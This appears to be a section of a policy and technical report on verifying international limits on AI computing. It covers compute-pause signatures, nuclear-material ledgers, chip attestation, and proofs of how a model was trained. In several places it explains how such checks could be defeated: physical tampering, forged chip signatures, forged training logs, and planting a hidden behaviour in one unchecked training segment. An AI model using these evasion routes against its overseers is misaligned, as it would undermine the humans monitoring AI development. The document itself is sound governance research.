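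### Weekly permission to run

A country can also lose computing power instead of money. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests making chips depend on international permission, but only if legal liability for harm proves too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare for very powerful AI.

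Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted component. The hardware would stop unless three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all provided signatures each week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't in practice authorise one country's chips and leave another's switched off. Optionally, each device could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a ledger, which would make it harder to pass them secretly to a favoured user.

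This removes the need for a deposit, because a country stands to lose the use of its chips. It also makes exemptions harder, because the hardware accepts only universal signatures. Buterin worries that laws requiring a shutdown, by contrast, would gradually make exceptions for armies.

But while the scheme enforces a pause, it doesn't show whether countries are complying with an agreement. The international bodies send permission to the chips, and the chips send nothing back. A chip would accept the same weekly signatures whether it was training a banned model or serving a permitted chatbot, so Country B would learn nothing about Country A's conduct from knowing that A's chips were running. The ledger entry would prove only that the three bodies had given permission that week. If they withheld it, someone would still have to check that the chips had stopped, and Buterin suggests random inspections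 for this.

B also could not use the signatures to punish only A, because a pause would stop B's chips too. The scheme is therefore a poor response to an ordinary violation, such as a late declaration, though it may suit an emergency that threatens both countries. Older chips without the component would keep working, and finding them would require something like the chip registers in MIRI's draft treaty. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap and thinks that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do now.

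### Ledgers for warheads and nuclear fuel

Researchers in arms control have mostly wanted ledgers for a more modest purpose, keeping records that several parties can trust. Lyndon Burford of King's College London set out the case in an October 2020 study, *The Trust Machine*. Dismantling a warhead under inspection produces a lot of sensitive data about where it has been, who inspected it and what they found. King's College London's *New report argues blockchain could help reduce nuclear risks* (2020) lists several uses for a ledger here, including an encrypted record of who has held each item and a network of sensors at remote sites that could automatically alert the parties to a possible violation. Countries without nuclear weapons could also help verify the data without being able to read it.

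Burford's most useful suggestion for AI may be what he calls a cryptographic escrow for declarations. A country submits its full declaration in encrypted form at the start and reveals it in stages as relations improve. It can't change the unrevealed parts without being detected. A country that did not want to disclose all its data centres at once might accept this more readily than an immediate public register, though it could still leave a site out of the declaration.

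The study compares what ledgers offer with what disarmament needs, and recommends that projects such as the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification add ledgers to their research. *Report of STUK Activities in FINSP, IPNDV and GICNT Initiatives in 2021* (Lång, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2022) describes the partnership's work the year after the study, including the publication of a report on tests of radiation detectors in Belgium, and does not mention ledgers.

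Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, developed a prototype ledger for civilian nuclear material, called SLAFKA, with the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, and the University of New South Wales. They launched it in Helsinki in March 2020. Its name combines "shared ledger" with SAFKA, Finland's existing database of nuclear material.

Finland had a particular interest in the pilot because it is building a repository more than 400 metres underground, where it plans to place spent fuel over about a century. Inspectors can't count the fuel once it is buried, so they will have to rely on the records. STUK told NEI Magazine that the pilot would test whether a blockchain could solve the problems of keeping and processing such records over the long term.

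The team used Hyperledger Fabric, which Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes as a popular framework for permissioned ledgers. SLAFKA has six fictional members: two power companies, a repository operator, and a national, a regional and a world regulator. A shipment works like this:

1. The sender records that a batch of material is leaving for another operator, and the ledger marks it "in transit".
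2. The recipient gets a notice but can't change anything about the batch yet.
3. When the material arrives, the recipient records the receipt and becomes the owner. If the recipient measures a different weight, it must enter that separately, so the discrepancy stays visible.
4. Each change resets the batch to "not verified". Only a regulator can mark it as verified, after an inspection.

Operators see only their own material, while regulators see everyone's. The international regulator gets less detail about exact locations. Regulators could follow changes as operators entered them instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report. At the time, the Finnish, European and international inspectors did not compare the balances in their separate databases, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time.

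### What the nuclear trials tested

SLAFKA showed that a permissioned ledger could take in, store and display nuclear accounts and produce the reports regulators require, while limiting what each member could see. According to the Stimson Center's *Safeguards Program Attends SLAFKA project kick-off*, SLAFKA would introduce operators and STUK to the technology without putting real data at risk, and STUK could use it for role-playing, strategy games and training.

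The trial did not test the ledger against a dishonest member. The team didn't try to make the prototype secure enough for real nuclear data. They also left out the rules by which other members approve an entry, partly because nobody had worked out such rules for nuclear material. Only the computer proposing an entry checked that it was valid, so in theory a member could approve its own invalid entry. Agreement among members is much of what distinguishes a shared ledger from an ordinary database, and it is the feature rival states would care about most.

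All the operators were also in one country. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (2019) describes a separate prototype for matching shipments to receipts, a task that can involve two countries. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues did the work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy.

No safeguards body appears to have adopted either prototype. The IAEA is the obvious candidate, and the obstacles there may be mainly political. In *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards*, Frazar, Vestergaard and colleagues (2019) report on a two-day workshop in Vienna that included 15 participants from nine IAEA member states. The share of participants who thought ledgers offered benefits for safeguards rose from 45% before the workshop to 100% after it. However, the group was small, and its instructors came from organisations that were already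 researching ledgers.

Workshop participants found nothing in existing agreements that would rule out a ledger, but they expected political trouble at the IAEA. The agency was watching the technology but not paying for research on it. At the start, 76% of participants thought the IAEA was best placed to pay, but by the end 76% thought national authorities should lead. Frazar and colleagues estimated that acceptance could take almost a decade. Two surveillance systems now in common use took the IAEA about five years to develop, test and deploy, and ledgers would raise more legal and political questions.

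Progress since then has been slow. The IAEA has no dedicated budget for safeguards research and relies on voluntary help from member states. Lång and colleagues list the tasks Finland was carrying out for the agency at the end of 2021, which included work on seals, training and a floating robot for inspecting spent fuel, but no work on ledgers. The IAEA's *Exploratory Cooperation on Safeguards Applications of Distributed Ledger Technology* (2025) is the listing for an event in Vienna on 30 January 2025. The agency was still calling its cooperation "exploratory" nearly five years after SLAFKA's launch, which suggests that it had not yet decided whether ledgers were worth using.

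### Why the nuclear ledgers had no stakes

SLAFKA admitted only known members and took no deposits from them. This is some evidence that regulators can share a ledger without a cryptocurrency, a token vote or payments to anonymous reporters. This design also avoids most of the costs in Lehmann's list. Outsiders can't buy votes because there are no voting tokens, although a government could still bribe or threaten an official.

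The trials are weaker evidence that stakes are unnecessary, because nobody tried stakes and found that they failed. SLAFKA's designers copied an existing reporting system in which power companies need licences, regulators have legal powers, and STUK carries out about 40 inspections a year. An operator that lies to STUK risks losing much more than a deposit. SLAFKA's team also expected inspectors to keep checking the material itself.

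The "verified" mark in SLAFKA has value because an inspector can enter the plant and look. Deposits might seem more useful in an AI agreement between the United States and China than in Finland, because the two states have no regulator above them. A deposit would give reporters a reason to be careful about what they signed, but it would not give them access to a data centre.

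## Hardware attestation: what a chip's signed report shows

Remote attestation is the main proposal for getting evidence out of a data centre without letting outsiders in, and it already exists as a commercial product. Before a company sends data to a rented computer, it wants proof that the machine will keep the data secret. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the chip itself provides this proof, so the customer doesn't have to take the operator's word for it. Under an AI agreement, a rival government would take the customer's place, and the operator would be the country under suspicion.

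### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Intel (2026), in its technical documentation, describe the procedure for NVIDIA's recent AI chips. In outline:

1. NVIDIA burns a secret signing key into each chip at the factory. No software can read the key, not even the chip's own firmware (its built-in system software). A certificate from the maker vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
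2. When the chip starts up, it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware and refuses to run anything unsigned. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next restart.
3. The chip "measures" what it has loaded, which means that it computes hashes of the firmware and its settings.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts the number and the measurements into a report and signs it. A report saved from last month would contain a different number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
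5. The verifier checks the chip's signature, then the signature on the chip's certificate, and so on up to a master key that it already trusts. This series of signatures is the certificate chain. The verifier also asks whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of expected values, or "golden measurements", which NVIDIA supplies.

If everything matches, the customer sends its secrets, such as the key that decrypts an AI model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this exchange as typically happening once, at start-up. A report dated 1 March therefore shows what the chip had loaded that day. A verifier who wants to know about the rest of the month must either trust that the hardware blocked any changes or ask for more reports.

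A sample report in Intel's documentation lists each AI chip's model name, unique number, and firmware and driver versions, along with whether debugging is switched off and whether each certificate is valid. The report ends with a single true-or-false result for all the chips. This result would be convenient for reporters in a staked network, but it comes from NVIDIA's own verification service, so a reporter who reads only that line is relying on NVIDIA's judgment.

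### From one chip to ten thousand

An AI chip can't provide this protection by itself, because the server's ordinary processor, made by Intel or AMD, loads the data and hands out the work. That processor has its own trusted execution environment, which runs a protected virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer and whose memory the server's owner can't read. The virtual machine and the AI chip agree on encryption keys and encrypt the data they exchange.

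Intel therefore recommends a composite report that covers both the processor and the AI chip. Its service verifies the processor and forwards the AI chip's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no report at all. Customers can run NVIDIA's check on their own machines, but the expected values and certificate status still come from NVIDIA.

Census Labs, a security company, tested this combination on Google's cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA H100s. The main steps worked, but the testers could not independently verify the firmware that the rest of the process depends on. They also criticised the signing arrangements for concentrating trust in the vendors. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have to trust American companies to certify American compliance. If China used its own chips, the United States would likewise have to trust Chinese companies.

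Large jobs are also harder to attest because NVIDIA's confidential modes cover at most eight AI chips in one server. On the generation that includes the H100, NVIDIA attests the eight chips and the four switches between them as a unit, but leaves the traffic between the chips unencrypted to improve performance. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic.

Intel's service accepts up to eight AI chips per request, so Country A's 10,000 chips would need at least 1,250 requests, which computers can handle easily. Nothing in the AI-chip section of the sample report links one server to another, so 1,250 valid reports could come from one large training run or from 1,250 unrelated jobs.

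Confidential mode seems to slow jobs only slightly, at least when they fit in one server. NVIDIA tested the Chinese model Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and roughly 400 gigabytes of weights, and found that confidential mode reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. Frontier models can be several times larger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on AI verification, concludes that current versions of the technology are typically impractical for frontier models and for large-scale training, the jobs that most proposed agreements would limit.

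### What the signature covers

In the earlier example, Country A's chips signed the hash of the program they ran and the number of hours they ran it. The AI-chip section of Intel's sample report contains neither. Software inside the protected virtual machine could record both, but then Country B would have to trust that software as well as the chip.

| What Country B wants to know | What a valid report from today's AI chips shows |
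|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, if the maker is honest and its keys are safe |
| Did it start with approved system software? | Yes |
| Which AI model did it run? | Only if trusted software on the server hashes the model and adds the hash to the evidence |
| How much work did it do? | No |
| Where is it? | No |
| Did the program obey the agreement? | No. A hash identifies a program without saying anything about what the program does |
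| What were other chips doing? | No |

The signed report leaves out how much work a chip did, partly by design. Chips have performance counters that measure how busy their parts are, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's full confidential mode switches these off because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. Confidential mode is meant to keep customers' work private, and it would hide a banned training run just as it hides a permitted chatbot.

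Future chips might also report how much computing they did, how their cluster was set up, or where they were. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (Hodgkins, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) presents these features as possibilities, with open questions about how to build them.

Even a complete list of programs would not show what each program does. Suppose Country A declares a program called "chatbot server, version 3", and its chips report the matching hash all month. The reports show only that A ran the file it declared. If nobody from Country B has examined the code, version 3 could contain a training routine. Examining the code may not be enough either, because A could deliberately make it hard to understand, and Baker and colleagues list checking such code as an open research problem.

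It is easier to check whether a company is running the model that an auditor tested. According to the workshop summary, this seems feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since companies want to know if an insider has tampered with a model. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. Attestation may therefore be better suited to agreements that require safety tests before release than to agreements that limit training.

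A chip may also send no report at all. NVIDIA's guarantees exclude attacks that only stop a machine from working, since no software can prevent the owner from cutting the power or the network connection. A chip that stops reporting may be broken, switched off, or doing work that A would rather not declare. The technology cannot distinguish these cases, so an agreement would have to state how long a chip may go without reporting before that counts as a violation.

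### EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute

One commercial product already combines chip reports with a ledger. In December 2024, EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute with Intel and NVIDIA (EQTY Lab, 2024). It runs in the trusted execution environments of Intel processors and NVIDIA AI chips, and records the data and code used to train, test or run a model. It can also halt an AI system that lacks a required control.

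The record is a list of hashes and signed reports, one for each step of the work. According to Hedera (2024), whose public ledger EQTY Lab uses, the software compiles them into a manifest and anchors it on the ledger with a timestamp. A council of large companies, including Dell, backs the ledger.

Hedera's best argument for timestamps is that they help people judge reports from a chip that turns out to have a security flaw. If researchers discover the flaw in June, a report from the previous March looks more trustworthy than one from July, provided that nobody can have backdated it. Reports made after a fix regain some credibility. This is an advantage over a folder of signed files. Timestamps help less against a state, because an intelligence agency might have known about the flaw long before anyone published it.

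Morrison (2025), writing for EQTY Lab in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, describes a demonstration in which the company recorded the training and testing of MindEye 2, an AI system for brain imaging. An auditor could then confirm the test results without repeating the work or seeing the details of the model, and could see that the computation ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. Morrison reports an overhead of about 10% of the computing, without giving test conditions. That is plausible given NVIDIA's figures for confidential mode alone, but nobody outside EQTY Lab appears to have measured it.

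There is also little evidence of actual use. EQTY Lab said it had delivered the product to its "first clients" in December 2024, in fields such as finance and the life sciences, but did not name any. Hedera announced the same day that the product would launch in the first quarter of 2025. The only project named in its announcement is ClimateGPT, a model the two companies worked on with support from the United Arab Emirates, which dates from 2023, before the product existed. As of December 2026, no independent test or named customer seems to be public.

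None of these accounts describes reporters who post deposits. Verifiable Compute is therefore evidence, based on the makers' claims, that chips can send data to a ledger, but not that a staked network can judge that data.

A more demanding test may be coming. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install verification tools on two servers with eight H100s each and let an independent team attack them. The claims under test are where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. Lucid, which sells such tools, will not see the attackers' plan in advance, and has promised that the results will come out even if they are bad. (Sixteen H100s is also the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.)

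### When the suspect owns the building

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the security guarantees of products from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, as Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports.

The makers mostly reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice from 28 October 2025, repeats that attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD (2025) took the same position that day and said it did not plan a fix. Two months earlier, NVIDIA had published a white paper in which it promised protection against "basic physical attacks" but excluded "sophisticated" ones. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates, dated December 2025, for a different problem that also requires physical access, though AMD described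 them as an additional layer of defence and still considers the attack out of scope.

The makers do accept responsibility for flaws that an attacker can exploit through software alone. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes one that whoever controls a server's main software could have used against a protected virtual machine, and AMD has released a fix. A February bulletin from AMD (2026) lists more flaws, including one rated 4.6 out of 10 for severity that might have exposed some protected data. The signed reports give software versions, so a remote verifier can reject any chip that hasn't had the update, but it has no similar way to tell whether someone has opened the case.

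Leaving out physical attacks makes sense when a cloud company guards the building, but not when Country A does. A's engineers could study the machines for months, with a national budget and no fear of prosecution. They also wouldn't have to defeat every chip, because a signing key taken from one genuine chip could make false reports look authentic.

One answer is to put the servers in enclosures that resist tampering or at least leave evidence of it. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. At the AViD workshop, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised in May 2026 for more than 100 researchers and engineers, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware, with attacks by states in mind.

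*AViD Workshop 2026* says that tampering by someone with physical access is difficult to prevent, and suggests several layers of defence to make secret attacks more expensive. It judges that attestation reports generated inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state are "likely to be insufficient on their own". It recommends combining them with measurements taken from outside the chips, so that a cheating state would have to forge a report's signature and also make the building's power use match the report.

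### Who made the chip

Enclosures protect a chip only after it arrives. A maker could have built in a hidden function beforehand, or a supplier could have done so without the maker's knowledge, and the chip would still sign perfectly valid reports. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any scheme that relies on features inside chips. They want researchers to work on three tasks:

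- developing a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design;
- producing open designs for the security features, which experts from both sides could examine closely;
- getting those designs into leading AI chips.

The last of these depends on companies that compete on speed and keep their designs secret.

Speakers at the AViD workshop described partial solutions. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, a company that works on ledger technology, explained how open-source hardware could make inspection easier. Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that formal verification, in which a computer proves mathematically that a design behaves as specified, is becoming cheaper and could remove many vulnerabilities. But a proof about a design helps Country B only if the factory built that design, and checking that requires scanning the chip.

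The alternative is to leave the existing chips alone and surround them with equipment that both countries have vetted. Baker and colleagues think this may be the best way to adapt hardware that is already installed, although features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It is also easier for two rivals to agree on, because they could jointly inspect a few simple devices and guard a small computing cluster for the analysis without first trusting each other's most complicated product.

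*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes a system for rival states that uses no trusted AI chips. It acknowledges that the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, so that neither could hide a data centre, but sets this problem aside as mainly political.

Better chips would also create a new worry that a rival could turn them off. Hodgkins and colleagues discuss hardware that enforces rules as well as reporting on compliance, and a chip that can enforce a rule can presumably also be made to stop working. Few governments would install thousands of chips with that risk. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such features and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

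### Reports of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography

Everything so far assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. In early December 2026 that assumption became less secure.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA explained that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods.

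Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of this in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the method. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

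Two days later, the New York Times cited unnamed sources who placed the weakness in elliptic curves, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies that found the weakness have therefore confirmed that it exists, but the claim that it lies in elliptic curves rests on press reports, which fit Prince's advice.

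Elliptic-curve cryptography makes pairs of keys, one secret and one public. Computing the public key from the secret one is easy, but computing the secret key from the public one is supposed to be practically impossible. Anyone who could do it could sign as the owner of any public key they had seen.

Attestation can't adapt to that quickly. *The Half-Life of Trust* (2026), a technical note from April that considers the same danger from future quantum computers, points out that attestation on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips depends on elliptic-curve keys that the makers fuse into the silicon. A software update can't replace those keys, so changing them means replacing the hardware, which takes years. In Intel's sample report, the certificate chain for each AI chip expires on 31 December 9999.

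With such an attack, a cheating state could write false reports on any computer, without having to tamper with a chip, and could backdate them. The ledger helps against backdating. If the hash of a genuine report went onto the ledger in 2026, someone who forges a different version in 2029 won't be able to point to a matching entry. This protection depends on hashes and on each member keeping its own copy of the ledger, and none of the December reports suggests that hashes are at risk.

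But ledgers also use signatures, and many rely on elliptic curves. Reporters sign their answers and control their deposits with secret keys. An attacker who worked out a reporter's key could take the deposit, or sign a false answer in the reporter's name and cause the contract to punish an innocent reporter. Forged signatures would undermine slashing even in the cases that now need the least human judgement. Ledgers can at least adopt new signatures through a software change, if their users agree.

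Leading AI companies and intelligence agencies are the most likely to be able to forge chip signatures first, and they are also the organisations that an AI agreement would try to restrain. VandeHei reports that American officials fear China could steal the research. A government that could forge the signatures would have good reason to keep this secret, and its rival would go on accepting the reports. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, but chips that countries have already bought will keep their elliptic-curve keys for as long as they stay in service.

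## Experiments with proofs of how a model was trained

A country that could no longer rely on chip signatures might still find evidence in the training itself. Training changes a model's weights in many thousands of small steps, and each step follows from the previous weights, the data and the settings. Country B could re-run parts of a logged run, and if the results match the log, it has some reason to believe that Country A's declared code and data produced the declared model.

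Researchers have tested this idea since 2021, so far on a much smaller scale than the training an AI agreement would limit.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed two uses for a record of how a model was trained. It could settle disputes about stolen models, since a thief has the finished weights but only the real developer has the record. It could also show that a hired computer had done its share of the training correctly.

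While the model trains, the developer logs:

- the weights at regular intervals (each saved copy is a checkpoint);
- which examples each step used, with a hash of those examples so that nobody can swap them later;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far a step moves the weights.

The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can publish it with a timestamp on a public ledger.

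The verifier first checks the starting weights. A new model normally starts from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, and a standard statistical test shows whether the weights fit it. In the experiments, this test detected training after an average of seven steps in one network and after a single step in another. A developer who starts from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too. Without these rules, a country could do most of the training in secret and log only the last part.

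Next, the verifier measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, for example by squaring the change in every weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It then re-runs the stretches with the largest changes in each pass through the data, and accepts the log if its results are within a set tolerance of the logged ones.

The verifier picks the largest changes because honest training moves in small steps, so a log stitched together from two unrelated runs should contain one conspicuous jump. In the experiments, the jump was far larger than any honest step, and checking the largest step in each of 200 passes was enough to catch it. Checking 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

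The tolerance is necessary because identical code gives slightly different results each time. Jia and colleagues trained a small network twice from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, the two results were 0.96 apart. Re-running a single step gave an error of only 0.001. Software settings meant to remove randomness reduced the gap for the full run to 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier can therefore check short stretches of training but can't repeat a whole run and expect to get the same model.

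The networks were ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which classify images, trained on two standard sets of 50,000 small pictures each (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, so one checkpoint takes up about 92 megabytes. If the verifier checks the largest change in each of the 200 passes, the costs work out roughly as follows:

| ResNet-50 checkpoint saved | Storage | Share of the training the verifier re-runs |
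|---|---|---|
| After every step | 7.2 terabytes | 0.3% |
| Every 39 steps | 184 gigabytes | 10% |
| Once per pass through the data | 18 gigabytes | 100% |

Saving the weights with half as many digits halves the storage. Even then, the developer has to choose between storing a lot of data and making the verifier repeat a lot of the training.

These experiments are now out of date. Qwen 3.5, the Chinese model that NVIDIA tested in confidential mode, has about 17,000 times as many weights as ResNet-50. The security argument rested on a conjecture by Jia and colleagues that working backwards from finished weights to a plausible log would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later researchers used less computation than honest training to produce false logs that passed the check, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026).

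Forgeries that take little compute would be a serious problem for an AI agreement. If Country A had used its chips for a month to train a banned model, it could account for that month with a forged log of a permitted run.

### Traces of the training data

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a test for whether a developer trained a model on the data it declared. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just seen, because it temporarily memorises them. A verifier can therefore look for this effect by testing each checkpoint on the data listed just before it in the training log.

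Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, say that the method withstands several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but that the memorisation may not always occur. They also say that the method covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and the method would not cover that part of the training.

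An agreement that bans certain data, such as dangerous biological sequences, is harder to verify, because finding traces of the declared data is good evidence that the developer used it but weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else.

### SciCheck's spot-checks

SciCheck (Nguyen et al., November 2026) combines an updated form of proof-of-learning with a ledger so that scientists can confirm each other's results. A scientist experiments freely, then posts a "blueprint" that fixes the data, the model's design and the training procedure for one run. A second scientist trains their own model from the same blueprint and judges the first scientist's run in two ways.

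One is statistical. Both scientists record summary figures at every step, such as the size of the weight changes and whether they pointed in a consistent direction. A program trained on the verifier's record then checks the other scientist's record for anything unusual.

The other is a spot-check. At the end of each pass through the data, the scientist posts a single hash to the ledger, which commits them to all the checkpoints from that pass. The verifier then re-runs randomly chosen 50-step segments.

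Nguyen and colleagues trained 2,700 models of three simple types, each with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some simulated cheats tampered with the direction of the changes, some corrupted the data, and some skipped part of the training and invented the missing record. In the main experiment, SciCheck rejected every run with tampered changes or corrupted data. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one type of model and none for the other two.

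It was less reliable against invented records. If a share s of the segments is invented and the verifier draws k segments at random, the chance that every draw misses is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten draws:

| Share of the run invented | Highest share the formula lets through | Share SciCheck accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47%, depending on the type of model |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

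The figure of 47% is above the limit mostly because of unlucky draws. By the same formula, increasing the draws to 29 would catch a run with 10% invented at least 95% of the time, and about 300 draws would do the same for a run with 1% invented. These numbers do not depend on the run's length, which is encouraging for checking very long runs. But a developer who tampers with only one segment, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour, will probably escape detection. In these experiments, the chance of catching that was between 1.5% and 12%.

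The spot-check performed as well alone as with the statistical test, or slightly better. None of the statistical methods that Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish an invented record from an honest one. Re-running one submission's segments took less than a second and a half, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training, mainly because the verifier trains a complete model for comparison. The verifier can't simply skip this step, because it also uses that model to set the tolerance for the spot-check.

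Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger part. They also did not test against logs that cheats designed to survive re-running, which is how others defeated proof-of-learning. SciCheck assumes that the verifier reports honestly, but staked networks exist because verifiers may not.

### Getting two chips to agree

A tolerance leaves some room for cheating, so several researchers have tried to make training exactly repeatable. Rounding makes this difficult because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits of every result and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of parallel processes, and different types of chip divide them differently.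 Over a whole training run, the tiny discrepancies grow until the models trained on two types of chip are clearly different.

Srivastava and colleagues compute with extra digits and then round the result, so that differences between chips in the last digits usually disappear. Occasionally a number falls so close to the midpoint between two rounded values that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in the close cases, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

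With this method, three types of NVIDIA chip produced exactly the same weights when training ResNet-50 and when fine-tuning (further training) an existing GPT-2 language model with 117 million weights. The auditor can therefore compare hashes instead of measuring distances, and can detect any change to the training, however small. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage to get its error rate low, and even then the rate would not be zero.

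The auditor has to repeat the entire run. If the hashes differ, the two sides use the same halving procedure as some ledgers to find the exact step where their runs diverged. A judge with little computing power can then decide which side was wrong. A developer who refuses to answer in time fails the audit.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) write in *Verde* that this method adds 20–40% to training time and produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step, which would come to 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. They also object that rounding errors could in principle extend beyond the extra digits.

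All three chips came from one manufacturer. The United States and China may well train on chips from different manufacturers, and an auditor in one country would then have to reproduce a training run done on hardware it doesn't use.

### Verde and the single honest trainer

Verde comes closer to a ledger network than any other method of checking training so far. Most of its designers work at Gensyn, a company that wants to rent out computing power from many owners who have no reason to trust each other. Verde uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more parties and a referee intervenes only if their answers differ.

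For a disagreement between two trainers, Verde works like this:

1. Both trainers send the referee hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. The trainers re-run the stretch just before that point and save checkpoints more often. They repeat this until the dispute concerns one training step.
3. Each trainer lists every operation in that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, with hashes of what went in and what came out. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
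4. If the trainers disagree about the inputs or the order of operations, the referee can settle the matter from the agreed program and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee does that one operation itself.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power it would take to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers re-run less than 6% of the training during a dispute. For a language model with 8 billion weights, those checkpoints would take up a few hundred gigabytes.

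To get identical results from different chips, Arun and colleagues wrote software that forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. This stops the chips from using some of their parallel capacity, and the extra time varied a great deal:

| Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | NVIDIA T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | NVIDIA A100 | 312% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion weights) | NVIDIA T4 | 374% |
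| Training a Llama model (1 billion weights) | NVIDIA A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model (8 billion weights) | NVIDIA A100, larger memory | 126% |

At least two parties do the work, so training the 1-billion-weight model on A100s would take about 3.3 times as much total computing time as training it once in the ordinary way. For fine-tuning the larger model, the ratio would be about 4.5. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computing time as the calculation they prove.

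Verde's most attractive feature for a staked network is that it needs only one honest trainer, whereas UMA needs an honest majority. The referee decides disputes by arithmetic rather than by vote, so a contract could take the losers' deposits without the risk of punishing someone for being outvoted. If every trainer lies, however, the referee will still accept one of the false answers.

That one honest trainer could be hard to find for an AI agreement. Arun and colleagues want trainers who are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre, and they say someone has to pay these trainers for the original work as well as for disputes. Country A can't serve as both trainers. Country B would be glad to expose A, but it would need A's training data and code, which A is unlikely to hand over. The referee needs access to the data too. A neutral data centre guarded by both countries could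 act as the second trainer, though it would have to be enormous for a frontier model. If A never cheats, a private company in that role would face the verifier's dilemma, because it could save most of its costs by copying A's hashes.

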